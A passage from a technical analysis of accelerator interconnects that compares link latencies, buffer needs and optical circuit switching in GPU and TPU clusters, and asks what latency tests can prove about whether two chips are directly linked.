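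Intel's link was much simpler than a current scale-up link, though. It reached 16 gigabytes per second per fibre in each direction, half the rate Intel designed it for, and Howard's diagram shows no error-correction stage. Links running at 200 gigabits per second per lane need error correction, which adds nanoseconds of latency.

Using more lanes and running each one more slowly could avoid some of this delay. In *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, Kohli and Teissier (2026) argue that lanes below 64 gigabits per second have clear enough signals to work without DSPs and error correction. They favour VCSELs, a type of small laser, and their proposal is still far from mass production in scale-up networks. If it works, fibre length will account for a larger share of a link's delay. Nine metres of fibre would double the delay of a link with 46 nanoseconds of fixed latency, whereas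 doubling the delay of a link with 150 nanoseconds takes 31 metres.

### From GPU to GPU through a switch

In NVIDIA's racks and in most planned scale-up networks, a signal between two GPUs crosses at least one switch. It therefore passes through two cables and two sets of link circuits. APNIC estimates the parts of such a path through an Ethernet switch built for scale-up, with five metres of copper on either side:

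- 25 nanoseconds to pack the data for sending, and 25 to unpack it
- 150 nanoseconds for the link circuits on each of the two cables
- 23 nanoseconds in each cable
- 100 nanoseconds in the switch

The total is 496 nanoseconds one way, of which the cables take 46, or 9%. A UALink switch would cut the total to 471, since APNIC allows only 75 nanoseconds for that switch, and a general-purpose Ethernet switch would raise it to 596.

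Replacing the copper with 50 metres of fibre on either side raises the cable delay to 490 nanoseconds and the total to 940, before counting any optical modules. The total almost doubles, entirely because the cable is longer.

Switch makers publish larger numbers than APNIC's because they count the switch's own port circuits. insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk Ultra Ethernet Switch for HPC and AI* (2025) reports that Broadcom announced a switch latency of 250 nanoseconds for its Tomahawk Ultra chip. Techstrong TV's *Broadcom Tomahawk Ultra* specifies that this is the time from the first bit entering the chip's package to the first bit leaving it. A chart in Vaidya's 2026 presentation for Broadcom shows delays below 250 nanoseconds on every port at 800 gigabits per second. APNIC estimates that the port circuits could take 100 to 150 nanoseconds of such a figure, which leaves roughly 100 for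 the switching itself.

Broadcom also claims a latency of less than 400 nanoseconds from one accelerator to another, including the switch, according to News in the Channel's *Reimagining the Ethernet Switch*. That is about 100 nanoseconds less than APNIC's estimate for the same kind of path, and it would leave only about 150 nanoseconds for both accelerators and the cables.

There is no good figure for the latency of one NVSwitch hop. manishklach's personal technical site gives about 90 nanoseconds on top of the 500 for a direct link, but names no source. A switch adds a second cable with its own link circuits, and by APNIC's estimate those circuits alone would take 150 nanoseconds. Either NVIDIA's circuits are much faster than that or the 90 nanoseconds leave them out. The Next Platform reported that routing in an early NVSwitch took as long as routing in a GPU's own NVLink controller, but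 didn't say how long that was.

In *Every μs Matters*, a collaboration between ETH Zürich and NVIDIA, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) measured the whole path more reliably. They sent a single value back and forth between two Blackwell-generation GB200 GPUs. Each round trip contained two remote writes and two accesses to the GPUs' L2 caches. They estimated one cache access separately at 306 nanoseconds, subtracted two of these from the round trip and halved the rest, which gave 792 nanoseconds for one remote write.

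The 792 nanoseconds is well above the 100 to 250 nanoseconds that Bernadskiy and colleagues give for scale-up networks. Their range fits a single switch hop but is too low for a full trip between two GPUs. Cables in a GB200 rack are shorter than two metres, so signal travel through them accounts for at most about 20 of the 792 nanoseconds.

The scale-out network is much slower. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) examines an NVIDIA library that lets programs on one GPU read and write another GPU's memory. On servers with eight B200 GPUs, 512-byte transfers took 2.0 to 4.2 microseconds between GPUs in the same server, over NVLink, and 16.0 to 20.4 microseconds between servers, through InfiniBand network cards. Both ranges include time spent in software. Light travels more than three kilometres through fibre in 16 microseconds, so distance within a data centre adds little to the delay between servers.

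The table puts the figures side by side.

| Path | Delay (ns) | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear optical module | under 0.25 | vendor's claim | *1.6 t optical transceiver reduces latency*, undated |
| Optical module with DSP | 8–10 | vendor's claim | *1.6 t optical transceiver reduces latency*, undated |
| Copper cable with retimers and error correction | 85–110 | vendor's own measurement | *High Speed Optical Interconnect*, undated |
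| One NVSwitch hop | about 90 | unconfirmed, no source given | manishklach, undated |
| One low-latency Ethernet switch hop | under 250 | vendor's own figure | Vaidya, August 2026 |
| Core to core on two Intel chips, one metre of fibre | 119 | maker's own, part measured and part calculated | Howard, 2023 |
| Accelerator to accelerator, one Ethernet switch | under 400 | vendor's claim | News in the Channel, undated |
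| The same path with five-metre cables | 496 | outside estimate | APNIC, June 2025 |
| One write between GPUs over NVLink | 792 | measured, with NVIDIA co-authors | Shen and colleagues, July 2026 |
| 512 bytes between GPUs in one server, NVLink | 2,000–4,200 | measured, software included | *Demystifying NVSHMEM*, June 2026 |
| 512 bytes between servers, through network cards | 16,000–20,400 | measured, software included | *Demystifying NVSHMEM*, June 2026 |

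Design targets for scale-out networks are lower than the measured delays. Ultra Ethernet, a standard for AI clusters, aims for round trips of 1 to 20 microseconds, according to SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks*, and Vaidya puts scale-out round trips below 15 microseconds. These targets cover the network, while the measured delays also include time in the library and the GPU.

In multi-rack domains, extra switches may add more delay than the extra distance. If an NVL576 uses its second layer of switches in the usual way, a signal between racks crosses three switches instead of one. At Broadcom's 250 nanoseconds per switch, the two extra hops add 500 nanoseconds, as much as 100 metres of fibre, while the fibre between those racks would probably add 100 nanoseconds or less. NVIDIA's switches may be faster than Broadcom's, but they would have to be about five times as fast for the two delays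 to be equal.

### Data in flight and the memory it needs

Longer links also require more memory on the chips. A GPU that sends 1.8 terabytes per second, the Rubin rate for one direction, puts 1.8 kilobytes on its links every nanosecond. A signal takes 19.6 nanoseconds to travel through two metres of fibre and back, and the GPU sends about 35 kilobytes in that time. With 100 metres of fibre, the GPU sends about 1.8 megabytes during the round trip.

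The sender has to keep a copy of all this data because some of it may arrive damaged. APNIC gives a typical error rate, after correction, of one wrong bit in 10^15, which means one error every 2.8 hours on a 100-gigabit link. At the same rate, a GPU sending 14.4 terabits per second would have an error about every 70 seconds. Programs that read and write remote memory as if it were local can't tolerate missing data, and an uncorrected error can halt the work on a GPU.

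The usual remedy is link-level retry. The receiver acknowledges each good packet and rejects each bad one. In the version Vaidya describes, the sender repeats the rejected packet and everything it sent afterwards. The sender must keep a copy of each packet until the acknowledgement arrives, a round trip later.

The receiver also needs memory. Under credit-based flow control, it gives the sender credits for its free buffer space, and the sender never sends more than its credits cover. On a long link, the sender can use up its credits before new ones arrive and have to wait. According to APNIC, Ethernet's older method of pausing a sender needs twice as much buffer as credits do.

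To keep a link running at full speed, each of these buffers must hold at least

B = R × 2 × (f + 4.9 × L)

where R is the data rate and f is the fixed one-way latency of a single link. The next table uses 1.8 terabytes per second for R and APNIC's 150 nanoseconds for f. Its last column shows how fast the link could run if its designers had sized the buffers for ten metres and the owner then installed a longer fibre.

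| Length of fibre | In flight over a round trip | Buffer for full speed | Speed with a 10-metre buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 35 kB | 0.58 MB | 100% |
| 10 m | 0.18 MB | 0.72 MB | 100% |
| 30 m | 0.53 MB | 1.1 MB | 67% |
| 100 m | 1.8 MB | 2.3 MB | 31% |
| 500 m | 8.8 MB | 9.4 MB | 8% |

Lengthening a link from 2 to 100 metres puts 50 times as much data in the fibre but only quadruples the required buffer, because delay in the circuits means even a short link needs one. APNIC works through a similar case, a network with a round trip of two microseconds and 9.6 terabits per second per accelerator. Each accelerator needs a 2.4-megabyte buffer, which APNIC considers modest, although the memory uses chip area and power.

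Long links are a bigger problem for switches. Tomahawk Ultra handles 51.2 terabits (6.4 terabytes) per second. If all its links were 100 metres long, 6.3 megabytes would be in flight over a round trip, compared with 0.13 megabytes for two-metre links. One way to make a switch fast is to shrink its buffers and queues, as APNIC explains, so a switch designed for the lowest latency is likely to be poorly suited to long links.

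The chip's designers therefore influence the useful length of a link more than the maker of the optics does. A link longer than the designers planned for still works, but more slowly. Supporting the one-kilometre reach that some vendors advertise would take about 18 megabytes per buffer at Rubin's speed.

### How far memory reads and writes can go

Distance delays reads more than writes. The sender can treat a write as complete once the data has left, and the data reaches the other GPU after one trip. A read requires a request to go out and the data to come back, so each extra metre adds 9.8 nanoseconds instead of 4.9.

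A GPU can hide this delay by issuing many reads at once, but it has to keep track of all of them. UALink and similar designs move at most 256 bytes per request. At that size, a GPU would need about 7,000 requests under way to read at 1.8 terabytes per second over APNIC's Ethernet path, which has a round trip of 992 nanoseconds. With 50 metres of fibre on each side of the switch, it would need about 13,000.

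Programs often fall well short of that. In *Demystifying NVSHMEM*, bulk writes between GPUs in the same server reached 672 gigabytes per second, but bulk reads over the same links reached only 73. The paper attributes shortfalls of this kind to too few operations running at once, unevenly divided work, and synchronisation, and it stresses that neither figure is a fixed limit.

They also found that reading 512 bytes one element at a time took 2.0 microseconds, but reading 64 kilobytes that way took 58.6, because each thread had to finish one read before starting the next. If the elements were four bytes each, each of the 512 threads made 32 reads in a row, at about 1.8 microseconds per read. An extra 100 metres between the GPUs would add nearly a microsecond to every read and increase such a program's running time by roughly half.

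UALink is designed for short distances. Kalyanasundharam lists cables under four metres, one to four racks and less than a microsecond from request to response. A read through one switch crosses four cables, two on the way out and two on the way back. Four-metre cables add about 78 nanoseconds in total. Cables of 50 metres would add 980, leaving almost none of the microsecond for the circuits.

For some workloads, the delay from distance adds little to the cost. Shen and colleagues measured a language model running on four GPUs, which have to combine small partial results many times for each token they produce. They calculated that every microsecond removed from that exchange lowered the cost of the output by about 0.9%. If the relation holds in the other direction, 100 metres of extra fibre between the GPUs would add half a microsecond to an exchange made in one step, and less than half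 a percent to the cost. The estimate covers one model on a few GPUs, and models that split each layer over hundreds of GPUs communicate more. But it suggests that an operator with enough buffer memory could run a scale-up domain over 100 metres economically.

Links that carry memory reads and writes will probably stay within a few tens of metres. Kohli and Teissier give 1 to 30 metres as the typical size of a scale-up domain and call this a trade-off between computing power and travel time. A 30-metre link adds 147 nanoseconds to a write, which is 19% of the 792 nanoseconds that NVIDIA's GPUs already need, and a 100-metre link adds 62%. Kohli and Teissier report that Huawei and Google each plan domains of more than 9,000 accelerators. Domains that large would have to spread over many rows of racks, which would push link lengths towards the longer end of that range.

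## Four things that "adjacent" can mean

A scale-up domain that covers many rows of racks contains chips that work as one machine while standing tens of metres apart. Whether two such chips are adjacent depends on which relation between them the speaker has in mind. There are four candidates:

- Nearness: the cable path between the two chips is no longer than a set length D.
- Directness: nothing on the path between them receives, stores or forwards the data.
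- Common membership: both chips belong to the same scale-up domain.
- Bandwidth: one chip can send data to the other faster than a set rate R.

### What each property requires

Nearness is measured along the cable rather than in a straight line between the chips. Two servers may stand side by side in neighbouring racks, but a fibre routed between them through an overhead tray is still more than four metres long. If no cable joins the chips, the distance is the length of the shortest cable that could. Five metres is a reasonable value for D, because a signal between two GPUs in an NVL72 crosses two copper cables, each less than two metres long.

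A link that contains retimers or the DSPs in conventional optical modules can still be counted as direct, although a strictly literal definition would exclude it because these devices regenerate the signal. It makes more sense to treat them as part of the cable, because they have one input and one output and can't send the data anywhere else. A packet switch, by contrast, reads the address on each packet, holds the packet in a buffer if the output is busy, and chooses where to send it.

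Whether a chip belongs to a scale-up domain depends on configuration as well as wiring. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) surveys eleven families of scale-up links and describes a domain as a set of accelerators that can all reach one another under shared addressing, routing and management. In NVLink, UALink and several other systems, central software gives each chip an address and writes the forwarding tables when the system starts. UALink's ten-bit addresses allow for 1,024 accelerators.

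No single value of R in the bandwidth test works for every make of chip. A Rubin GPU can send 200 gigabytes per second over its slower scale-out network. Ironwood, Google's 2025 TPU, has six scale-up links of 100 gigabytes per second in each direction (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). A limit of 150 gigabytes per second would therefore accept two Rubin GPUs in different domains and reject two Ironwood chips with a scale-up link between them. The simplest fix is to set R a little above each chip's scale-out rate.

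Another option is to derive R from what a workload needs. Xu and colleagues do this for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, as it reads 8,192 tokens of text on eight accelerators. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers of two bytes for every token, or 268 megabytes in all. To combine partial results of that size by passing them around a ring, each accelerator sends

2 × 7/8 × 268 megabytes ≈ 470 megabytes

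Finishing in one to two milliseconds requires 235 to 470 gigabytes per second. Rubin's scale-out network would take about 2.3 milliseconds at its full rate, only slightly longer.

The scale-out network falls much further short when the model generates its answer one token at a time. Xu and colleagues assume a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds, a tenth of that time for communication, and two exchanges in each of 126 layers. That leaves 4 to 10 microseconds per exchange, less than the 16 microseconds that *Demystifying NVSHMEM* measured for one small transfer between servers. Bandwidth alone therefore does not reliably show whether two chips can work as one machine.

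Of the four properties, only domain membership reliably sorts chips into groups that don't overlap. If chip A shares a domain with chip B, and B shares it with C, then A shares it with C. This isn't true of nearness. If D is five metres and three chips sit in a line, four metres apart, each neighbouring pair is near, but the outer two chips are eight metres apart. It isn't true of directness either, because even if A and C each have a direct link to B, data from A to C may still have to pass through B. Counting groups from pairs that are near or directly linked therefore requires an assumption about how the pairs fit together.

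### Why one word was enough

When scale-up domains were small, the four tests mostly gave the same answer. In AMD's MI300X servers, for example, eight GPUs sit in one chassis and every pair has its own direct link. Any two of them are therefore near each other, directly linked, in the same domain and able to use the full bandwidth of the link they share.

Wiring every pair of chips directly works only for small groups. N chips need N(N − 1)/2 links, which is 28 for eight chips and 2,556 for 72, and each chip in a group of 72 would need 71 connections. Xu and colleagues consider such a full mesh practical mainly within a board or a box. Even with eight GPUs, NVIDIA's DGX-1 had NVLink between only some pairs, and the others exchanged data over PCIe, the ordinary connection between the parts of a computer.

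Larger copper domains put switches between the GPUs, which removed the direct links. Few people had reason to care, because the other three properties still went together. Two GPUs in one NVL72 are near each other, share a domain and have the full NVLink bandwidth between them. Two GPUs in separate NVL72 racks normally have none of these properties and no direct link either. Someone who knew that two GPUs were in the same rack could usually infer the other properties, so "adjacent" could stand for all three.

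### Pairs that pass some tests and fail others

Two GPUs in the same rack have never been certain to pass all four tests. An operator may put several eight-GPU servers in one rack, each with its own domain. GPUs in different servers are then within five metres of each other but fail the other three tests, because their data has to cross the scale-out network.

Such GPUs can still work on the same copy of a model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs, eight to a server, and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs, or eight servers. Xu and colleagues calculate that one copy of the model occupied 1,024 GPUs during training, but they warn that this is not evidence of a scale-up domain of that size.

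Software can create the same situation inside an NVL72. NVIDIA's management program, Fabric Manager, can divide an NVLink domain into partitions, and GPUs in different partitions can't reach one another over NVLink. Two GPUs on neighbouring trays can therefore stop sharing a usable domain without any change to the cabling. UALink has a similar feature, the Virtual Pod, which gives one customer a subset of the accelerators. Each accelerator can belong to only one pod at a time.

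Two GPUs in an unpartitioned NVL72 pass every test except directness. Each GPU has NVLink cables only to switches, so none of the rack's 2,556 GPU pairs has a direct link in the strict sense. A rule that required a direct link would exclude NVIDIA's main scale-up product. A rule that allowed at most one switch between GPUs would include it, but the verifier would then have to consider what the switch does with the data.

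The UALink 2.0 standard allows a switch to add up partial results from several accelerators as they pass through. If a customer encrypts this traffic, the switch has to decrypt the data, add it up and encrypt the result. Xu and colleagues note that the switch then becomes part of the hardware the customer has to trust. A direct link avoids this because there is no switch between the accelerators.

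In the planned NVL576, two GPUs in different racks share a domain, but they are neither directly connected nor near each other. The path between them passes through three switches, one of them in the second layer, and several metres of fibre. Whether they count as near depends on the arbitrary choice of D, though, and a verifier who set it at 25 metres would probably count them as near.

Their bandwidth depends on how many links run from the switches in each rack to the second layer. Suppose those links could carry only a third of what the rack's GPUs can send. If every GPU sent data to other racks at once, each would get 600 gigabytes per second instead of 1,800. That is still three times Rubin's scale-out rate, so the pair would pass, though with less margin than two GPUs in the same rack. If only a few GPUs were sending, each could get the full rate. The same question applies to Huawei's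 CloudMatrix 384, which also has two layers of switches.

Unlike the NVL72 pair, two chips joined by 50 metres of unbroken fibre are far apart. Their link is more direct than any between two GPUs in an NVL72, because nothing on the path reads or forwards the data. The fibre alone doesn't determine the other two properties, since it can carry a scale-up protocol or ordinary Ethernet. The chips share a domain if they run a scale-up protocol under common management. They also have enough bandwidth if the link has enough lanes and the chips have enough buffer memory for the longer round trip.

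Google's TPU pods already use links of this kind, joining racks through optical circuit switches. The switches also let the operator change which chips a link connects.

### How an optical circuit switch steers light

*Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes Palomar, Google's own design. It has 136 ports on each side and can connect any port on one side to any port on the other.

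1. A lens turns the light from an incoming fibre into a narrow beam.
2. The beam hits a tiny gold-coated mirror, which tilts to aim it at a mirror in another array.
3. That mirror tilts so that the beam leaves in line with the chosen outgoing fibre.
4. Another lens focuses the beam into that fibre.

Each mirror turns about two axes, so the switch has four angles to set. It needs all four because the beam must arrive at the right point (two coordinates) and from the right direction (two angles).

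The mirrors have to be aimed very accurately. Each unit stores the voltages that roughly position the mirrors for each of the 18,496 possible connections (136 × 136). A camera then monitors a separate beam of a different wavelength reflected off the same mirrors, and the control software adjusts their angles until as much light as possible gets through. The signal typically loses less than two decibels, so at least 63% of the light comes out.

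Unlike the co-packaged switches in the NVL576, an optical circuit switch never converts the light into electricity, so it can't read or buffer packets. The same unit works for any data rate or protocol.

The only delay an optical circuit switch adds is the time light takes to cross it. Light takes about 3.3 nanoseconds to travel through a metre of air, so a one-metre path inside the switch would add less delay than an extra metre of fibre. Urata and colleagues put the delay of a comparable packet switch at several tens to hundreds of nanoseconds. A complete Palomar unit uses at most 108 watts.

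Two chips with only an optical circuit switch between them therefore have a direct link. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (Green, Yuki and Thottethodi, 2026) says that the switch's mirrors are "effectively creating a directly connected topology". But the switch can make the link much longer than the gap between the chips. If two racks stand side by side and the switch is 30 metres away, the light has to travel 60 metres, so the chips fail the nearness test.

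### How long a change takes

Urata and colleagues report that a commercial optical circuit switch usually takes 10 to 20 milliseconds to change a connection. The control software and the movement of the mirrors account for most of that time, and the receivers at the ends of the fibre then have to adjust to the new signal. Other technologies range from a robot that moves plugs on a patch panel, which takes minutes per connection, to devices that steer light by its wavelength, which can switch in nanoseconds but lose more of the signal.

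A whole system can take much longer to reconfigure than its optical part. *RADICAL* (2026) presents a small test cluster with a newer type of optical switch. The light on one new path took about 334 microseconds to rise from 10% to 90% of full strength. Over 150 consecutive reconfigurations, interruptions at the servers lasted 316 to 380 milliseconds, about a thousand times as long. Most of the delay came from the hosts, their software and the links re-establishing themselves. Better engineering could probably shorten it.

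Even 380 milliseconds at the start is negligible for a training job that lasts days. *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) relies on this in its design for connecting more than 100,000 chips through optical circuit switches, which the operator would set once at the start of each large job.

Other researchers want to change connections much more often. *To Reconfigure or Not to Reconfigure* (2026) examines groups of GPUs that would change their links between the rounds of a single data exchange. Each change takes time, so the method has to weigh that delay against the faster transfers that better-placed links allow. If the switches take milliseconds, frequent changes rarely look worthwhile for exchanges that last only a millisecond or two. Microsecond switches could give a chip several different neighbours during one exchange.

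### Neighbours on demand in Google's pods

Google has used optical circuit switches in its TPU pods since the TPU v4, which it first deployed in 2020. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The 64 chips in each rack form a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Every chip has six links, one in each direction along three axes. Only the links that leave the cube's six faces run over fibre, and they go to the optical switches.

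The 64 chips have 384 link ends in total. The 144 copper links inside the cube use 288 of these, and the other 96 (16 on each of six faces) connect to fibre. So a quarter of the link ends can be connected to a different chip without anyone touching a cable. Only the eight chips in the middle of the cube have no fibre link.

The two fibres from each pair of opposite positions on a cube's faces go to the same optical switch, so the pod has 48 switches, each connected to all 64 cubes. A switch can therefore connect a fibre from one face to the fibre at the opposite position on any cube in the pod, including the same cube, but not to a fibre that goes to a different switch.

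If a customer asks for 64 chips, the switch connects a chip on the right-hand face of cube A to the one opposite it on the left-hand face of the same cube, which closes the row into a ring. The two chips are in one rack, but the light between them travels out to the switch and back. If the next customer asks for 128 chips, the switch can connect the same chip to one on the left-hand face of cube B, which may stand several rows of racks away. This gives the chip a new direct neighbour without moving any cables.

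Google calls the group of chips assigned to one job a slice. With the earlier TPU v3, a 256-chip slice needed a contiguous block of 256 idle chips. With the TPU v4, the scheduler could use any four free 64-chip cubes in the pod. In Jouppi and colleagues' sample from one day in November 2022, more than half of the slices had more than 64 chips and so needed links between cubes.

Customers could also choose the shape of the slice. One option was a twisted torus, which shifts some of the connections between cubes so that data has fewer steps to travel in the worst case. In slices of 128 chips, the twist raised the measured throughput of an exchange among all chips by a factor of 1.63. Changing from an ordinary torus required no recabling. Google kept the shape fixed for a whole training job, but Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this was not a fundamental limit of the switches. The optical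 parts, including fibre, accounted for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

The switches also separate customers. If two slices have no light path between them, chips in one can't reach chips in the other over the scale-up network, even if their racks touch. Within a slice, most pairs of chips are not neighbours. Each TPU contains a router that forwards traffic for other chips. In a ring of k chips, the farthest one is k/2 steps away for even k, so the longest route in a full 16 × 16 × 16 pod is

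8 + 8 + 8 = 24 links

Each chip in such a pod links directly to six of the other 4,095. Pairs without a direct link are still in the same domain, but other TPUs forward their data, which shares bandwidth with other traffic on each link it crosses.

### The current TPU generation

Ironwood keeps the TPU v4 layout. A pod has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes, enough for four jobs of 2,048 chips with 16 cubes to spare. Google chose this unusual size so that the scheduler can replace a cube that is down with a spare. The 2026 account by Jouppi and colleagues describes the optical switches as a physical layer beneath the links between the chips.

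Google introduced its eighth TPU generation in April 2026 and split it into two chips. The TPU 8t, for training, keeps the torus. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, writes in the post *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a pod has 9,600 chips and twice the previous generation's bandwidth between chips. That is 150 cubes of 64 chips each.

ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) gives each TPU 8t 19.2 terabits per second of scale-up bandwidth and 400 gigabits per second of scale-out. The scale-up figure probably adds both directions, because Ironwood's six links total 9.6 terabits per second when counted that way. If so, and if the TPU 8t also has six links, each link would carry 1.6 terabits per second one way, four times the chip's scale-out rate, and direct neighbours would comfortably pass the bandwidth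 test.

The TPU 8i, designed to run trained models, has a new layout called Boardfly. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* describes copper cables that join blocks of four chips into groups of 32, and optical circuit switches that link 36 groups into a pod. That makes 1,152 chips, but Tom's Hardware gives the maximum in use as 1,024, which would leave four groups as spares.

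*Shiftfly* (2026) describes what this means for individual chips. Each group has 40 optical ports and uses 35 of them to reach the 35 other groups, with one link to each. If each link ends on a single chip on each side, only one of the 1,024 pairs of chips across two groups is directly linked. The farthest pairs are seven links apart, with up to three inside each group and one optical link between the groups. This is far fewer than the 24 in a full TPU v4 pod, but the path still runs through other chips.

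Google added two more versions in November 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Outside Google, reconfigurable scale-up networks are mostly research designs. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) mentions InfiniteHBD, which puts the optical switching in the transceivers at the ends of the fibres instead of in a central box. Its designers report that it costs 31% as much as an NVL72. An inspector who found every switch cabinet in the hall would still miss the parts of such a network that decide which chips are neighbours.

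### Why a proof of adjacency can expire

A claim that two chips have a direct link is true only for a particular time, because the link can change. A copper link lasts until someone with access to the rack moves the cable, which takes minutes. An optical circuit switch changes links by moving its mirrors, so a test shows only which chips were connected at that moment. The operator could connect them to different chips a few hundredths of a second later.

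An operator could exploit this by arranging the links one way for inspections and another way for work. Suppose a verifier tests once an hour, the operator reconfigures the links before and after each test, and each change interrupts the system for 380 milliseconds, the longest time in the *RADICAL* experiment. The interruptions would take 0.76 seconds an hour, or 0.02% of the operator's time. The actual loss would probably be larger, because a training job has to stop, save its state and restart if its network changes shape. Even so, a short test at a predictable time would be weak evidence of how the links are arranged between tests.

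Neighbours can also change for innocent reasons. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* reports that the TPU 8t system detects faulty links and routes around them without stopping the job, and reconfigures hardware around failures without human help. An honest operator might therefore not know in advance which chips will be linked at a given hour, and a verifier who found a different arrangement on a second visit could not treat the change as proof of cheating.

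The copper inside a TPU cube or an NVL72 can't be rearranged this quickly, and neither can the racks. Even with the cables fixed, the software that partitions an NVL72 can move a GPU from one group to another without an optical switch.

The table applies the four tests to each kind of pair, with D set at five metres and R just above the chip's scale-out rate.

| Pair of chips | Near | Direct | Same scale-up domain | Bandwidth above R |
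|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs in an eight-GPU full mesh | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two GPUs in one rack, in servers with separate domains | yes | no | no | no |
| Two GPUs in one NVL72 | yes | no, one switch | yes, unless software partitions the rack | yes |
| Two GPUs in different racks of an NVL576 | no | no, three switches | yes | probably, depending on the links between racks |
| Two chips on 50 metres of unbroken fibre | no | yes | if they run a scale-up protocol under common management | if the link has enough lanes and buffer memory |
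| Two TPUs joined through an optical circuit switch | usually not | yes, until the mirrors move | yes, while they are in one slice | yes |
| Two TPUs in one slice that are not neighbours | sometimes | no, other TPUs forward the data | yes, while they are in one slice | only when other traffic is light |

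## What a latency limit can prove when fast links are long

A latency test takes one measurement, but getting from that measurement to the claim that two chips share a direct link takes an argument:

1. The reply arrived within a time T.
2. The replying chip is therefore within a distance D.
3. Chips within D have a direct link.
4. Chips farther away than D have no direct link.

A short signal time implies a short distance, because no signal travels faster than light. While copper kept fast links short, it was also reasonable to guess that chips joined by a fast link were close together and that neighbouring chips were linked. Neither guess is safe with optical links, because an owner can join chips 50 metres apart and leave neighbouring chips unconnected.

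### A short reply still means a short distance

The verifier can set T by turning the distance formula around. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) gives the usual form:

T = 2 × D / c + t

Here c is again the speed of light in a vacuum, and t is the time allowed for the reply. The formula holds for both fibre and copper.

The distance bound fails if the verifier calculates it using the speed of light in ordinary fibre, because a signal could travel faster through open air or through hollow-core fibre, which guides light along a channel of air. Suppose the time limit T leaves 490 nanoseconds for travel, just enough for a round trip through 50 metres of ordinary fibre. A signal moving at c could cover 73 metres and back in that time, so the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 73 metres.

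Uncertainty about the reply time usually loosens the bound more than the choice of signal speed does. Each nanosecond of uncertainty adds 15 centimetres, which hardly matters for a purpose-built circuit that replies in about a nanosecond, but an AI chip that has to fetch its reply from memory is far slower. *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025) reports that a GPU program on AMD's MI300A needs 500 nanoseconds to read the chip's own memory. If the verifier allows 500 nanoseconds and the prover finds a way to reply at once, the chip can be 75 metres farther away than the verifier thinks. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) warns that a prover could overclock a device to speed up a heavy calculation.

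The link's own circuits cause the same difficulty. If the verifier wants D to be 5 metres and allows 300 nanoseconds for the link circuits, based on APNIC's estimate of 150 each way, T is 333 nanoseconds. Intel's optical research link needed only 46 nanoseconds each way. Circuits that fast would leave 241 nanoseconds for travel, so the chip could be 36 metres away.

A dishonest party could also relay the challenge to another device, which distance bounding does not strictly detect.

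### Linked chips far apart, and near chips without a link

*Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (Poturalski, Papadimitratos and Hubaux, 2008) examines how a device can establish that another is in direct radio contact. It distinguishes physical neighbours, which are close together, from communication neighbours, which can exchange signals directly. A wall or interference can stop two nearby devices from receiving each other's signals. If a third device relays their messages, a timing test will show that the two are close together, and a protocol that equates closeness with contact will wrongly conclude that they are communicating directly.

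Two racks in a data centre can touch without a light path between them. *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026) explains that UALink lets accelerators connect either directly or through a switch, so even chips that run the same scale-up protocol at the same distance can be connected differently. A quick reply also does not establish bandwidth, because distance-bounding messages can be a single bit. A link that returns one bit quickly may carry only a tiny fraction of the 1.8 terabytes per second that a Rubin GPU sends over NVLink.

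A latency limit set for copper wrongly rejects long direct links. The verifier can raise the limit to accept them, but the higher limit also gives a signal enough time to pass through a switch.

### The length at which a direct fibre looks like a switched path

Compare two ways of joining the same kind of chip. One is a direct fibre of length L. The other runs through a switch and uses M metres of fibre in total. F is the fixed latency of the circuits at the two ends, and S is everything the switch adds, including its port circuits. The round trips take

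direct: 2 × (F + 4.9 × L)

switched: 2 × (F + S + 4.9 × M)

and they are equal when

L − M = S / 4.9

So a direct fibre takes as long as the switched path when it is S / 4.9 metres longer. That difference is about 20 metres if S is 100 nanoseconds and about 61 metres if S is 300 nanoseconds, both illustrative values. APNIC's estimates for an Ethernet scale-up switch and the second set of link circuits it requires add up to 250 nanoseconds, which would make the difference 51 metres.

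F cancels out, so the speed of the end circuits doesn't matter as long as both paths use the same ones. A switched path inside one rack has an M of only a few metres. A 30-metre direct fibre therefore has a higher latency than such a path through a 100-nanosecond switch, so no single latency limit can accept the fibre and reject the switch.

Poturalski and colleagues proved a general version of this. In their model, devices have perfect clocks and can use any cryptography. Even so, no protocol based on timing alone can reliably identify direct connections if an intermediary can forward messages with a delay shorter than R / v, where R is the length of the longest direct connection the protocol must recognise and v is the signal speed.

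The proof compares two arrangements. In one, devices A and B are far apart and directly connected. In the other, they are closer together but not connected, and an intermediary forwards each message after a pause, chosen so that the message arrives exactly when it would have over the direct connection. A and B receive the same messages at the same times in both arrangements, so they reach the same conclusion about whether they are directly connected, and it is wrong in one of them. Signatures don't help, because they identify the device that created a message, not the device that last sent it. Poturalski and colleagues also showed that a timing protocol does work if every intermediary takes at least R / v to forward a message.

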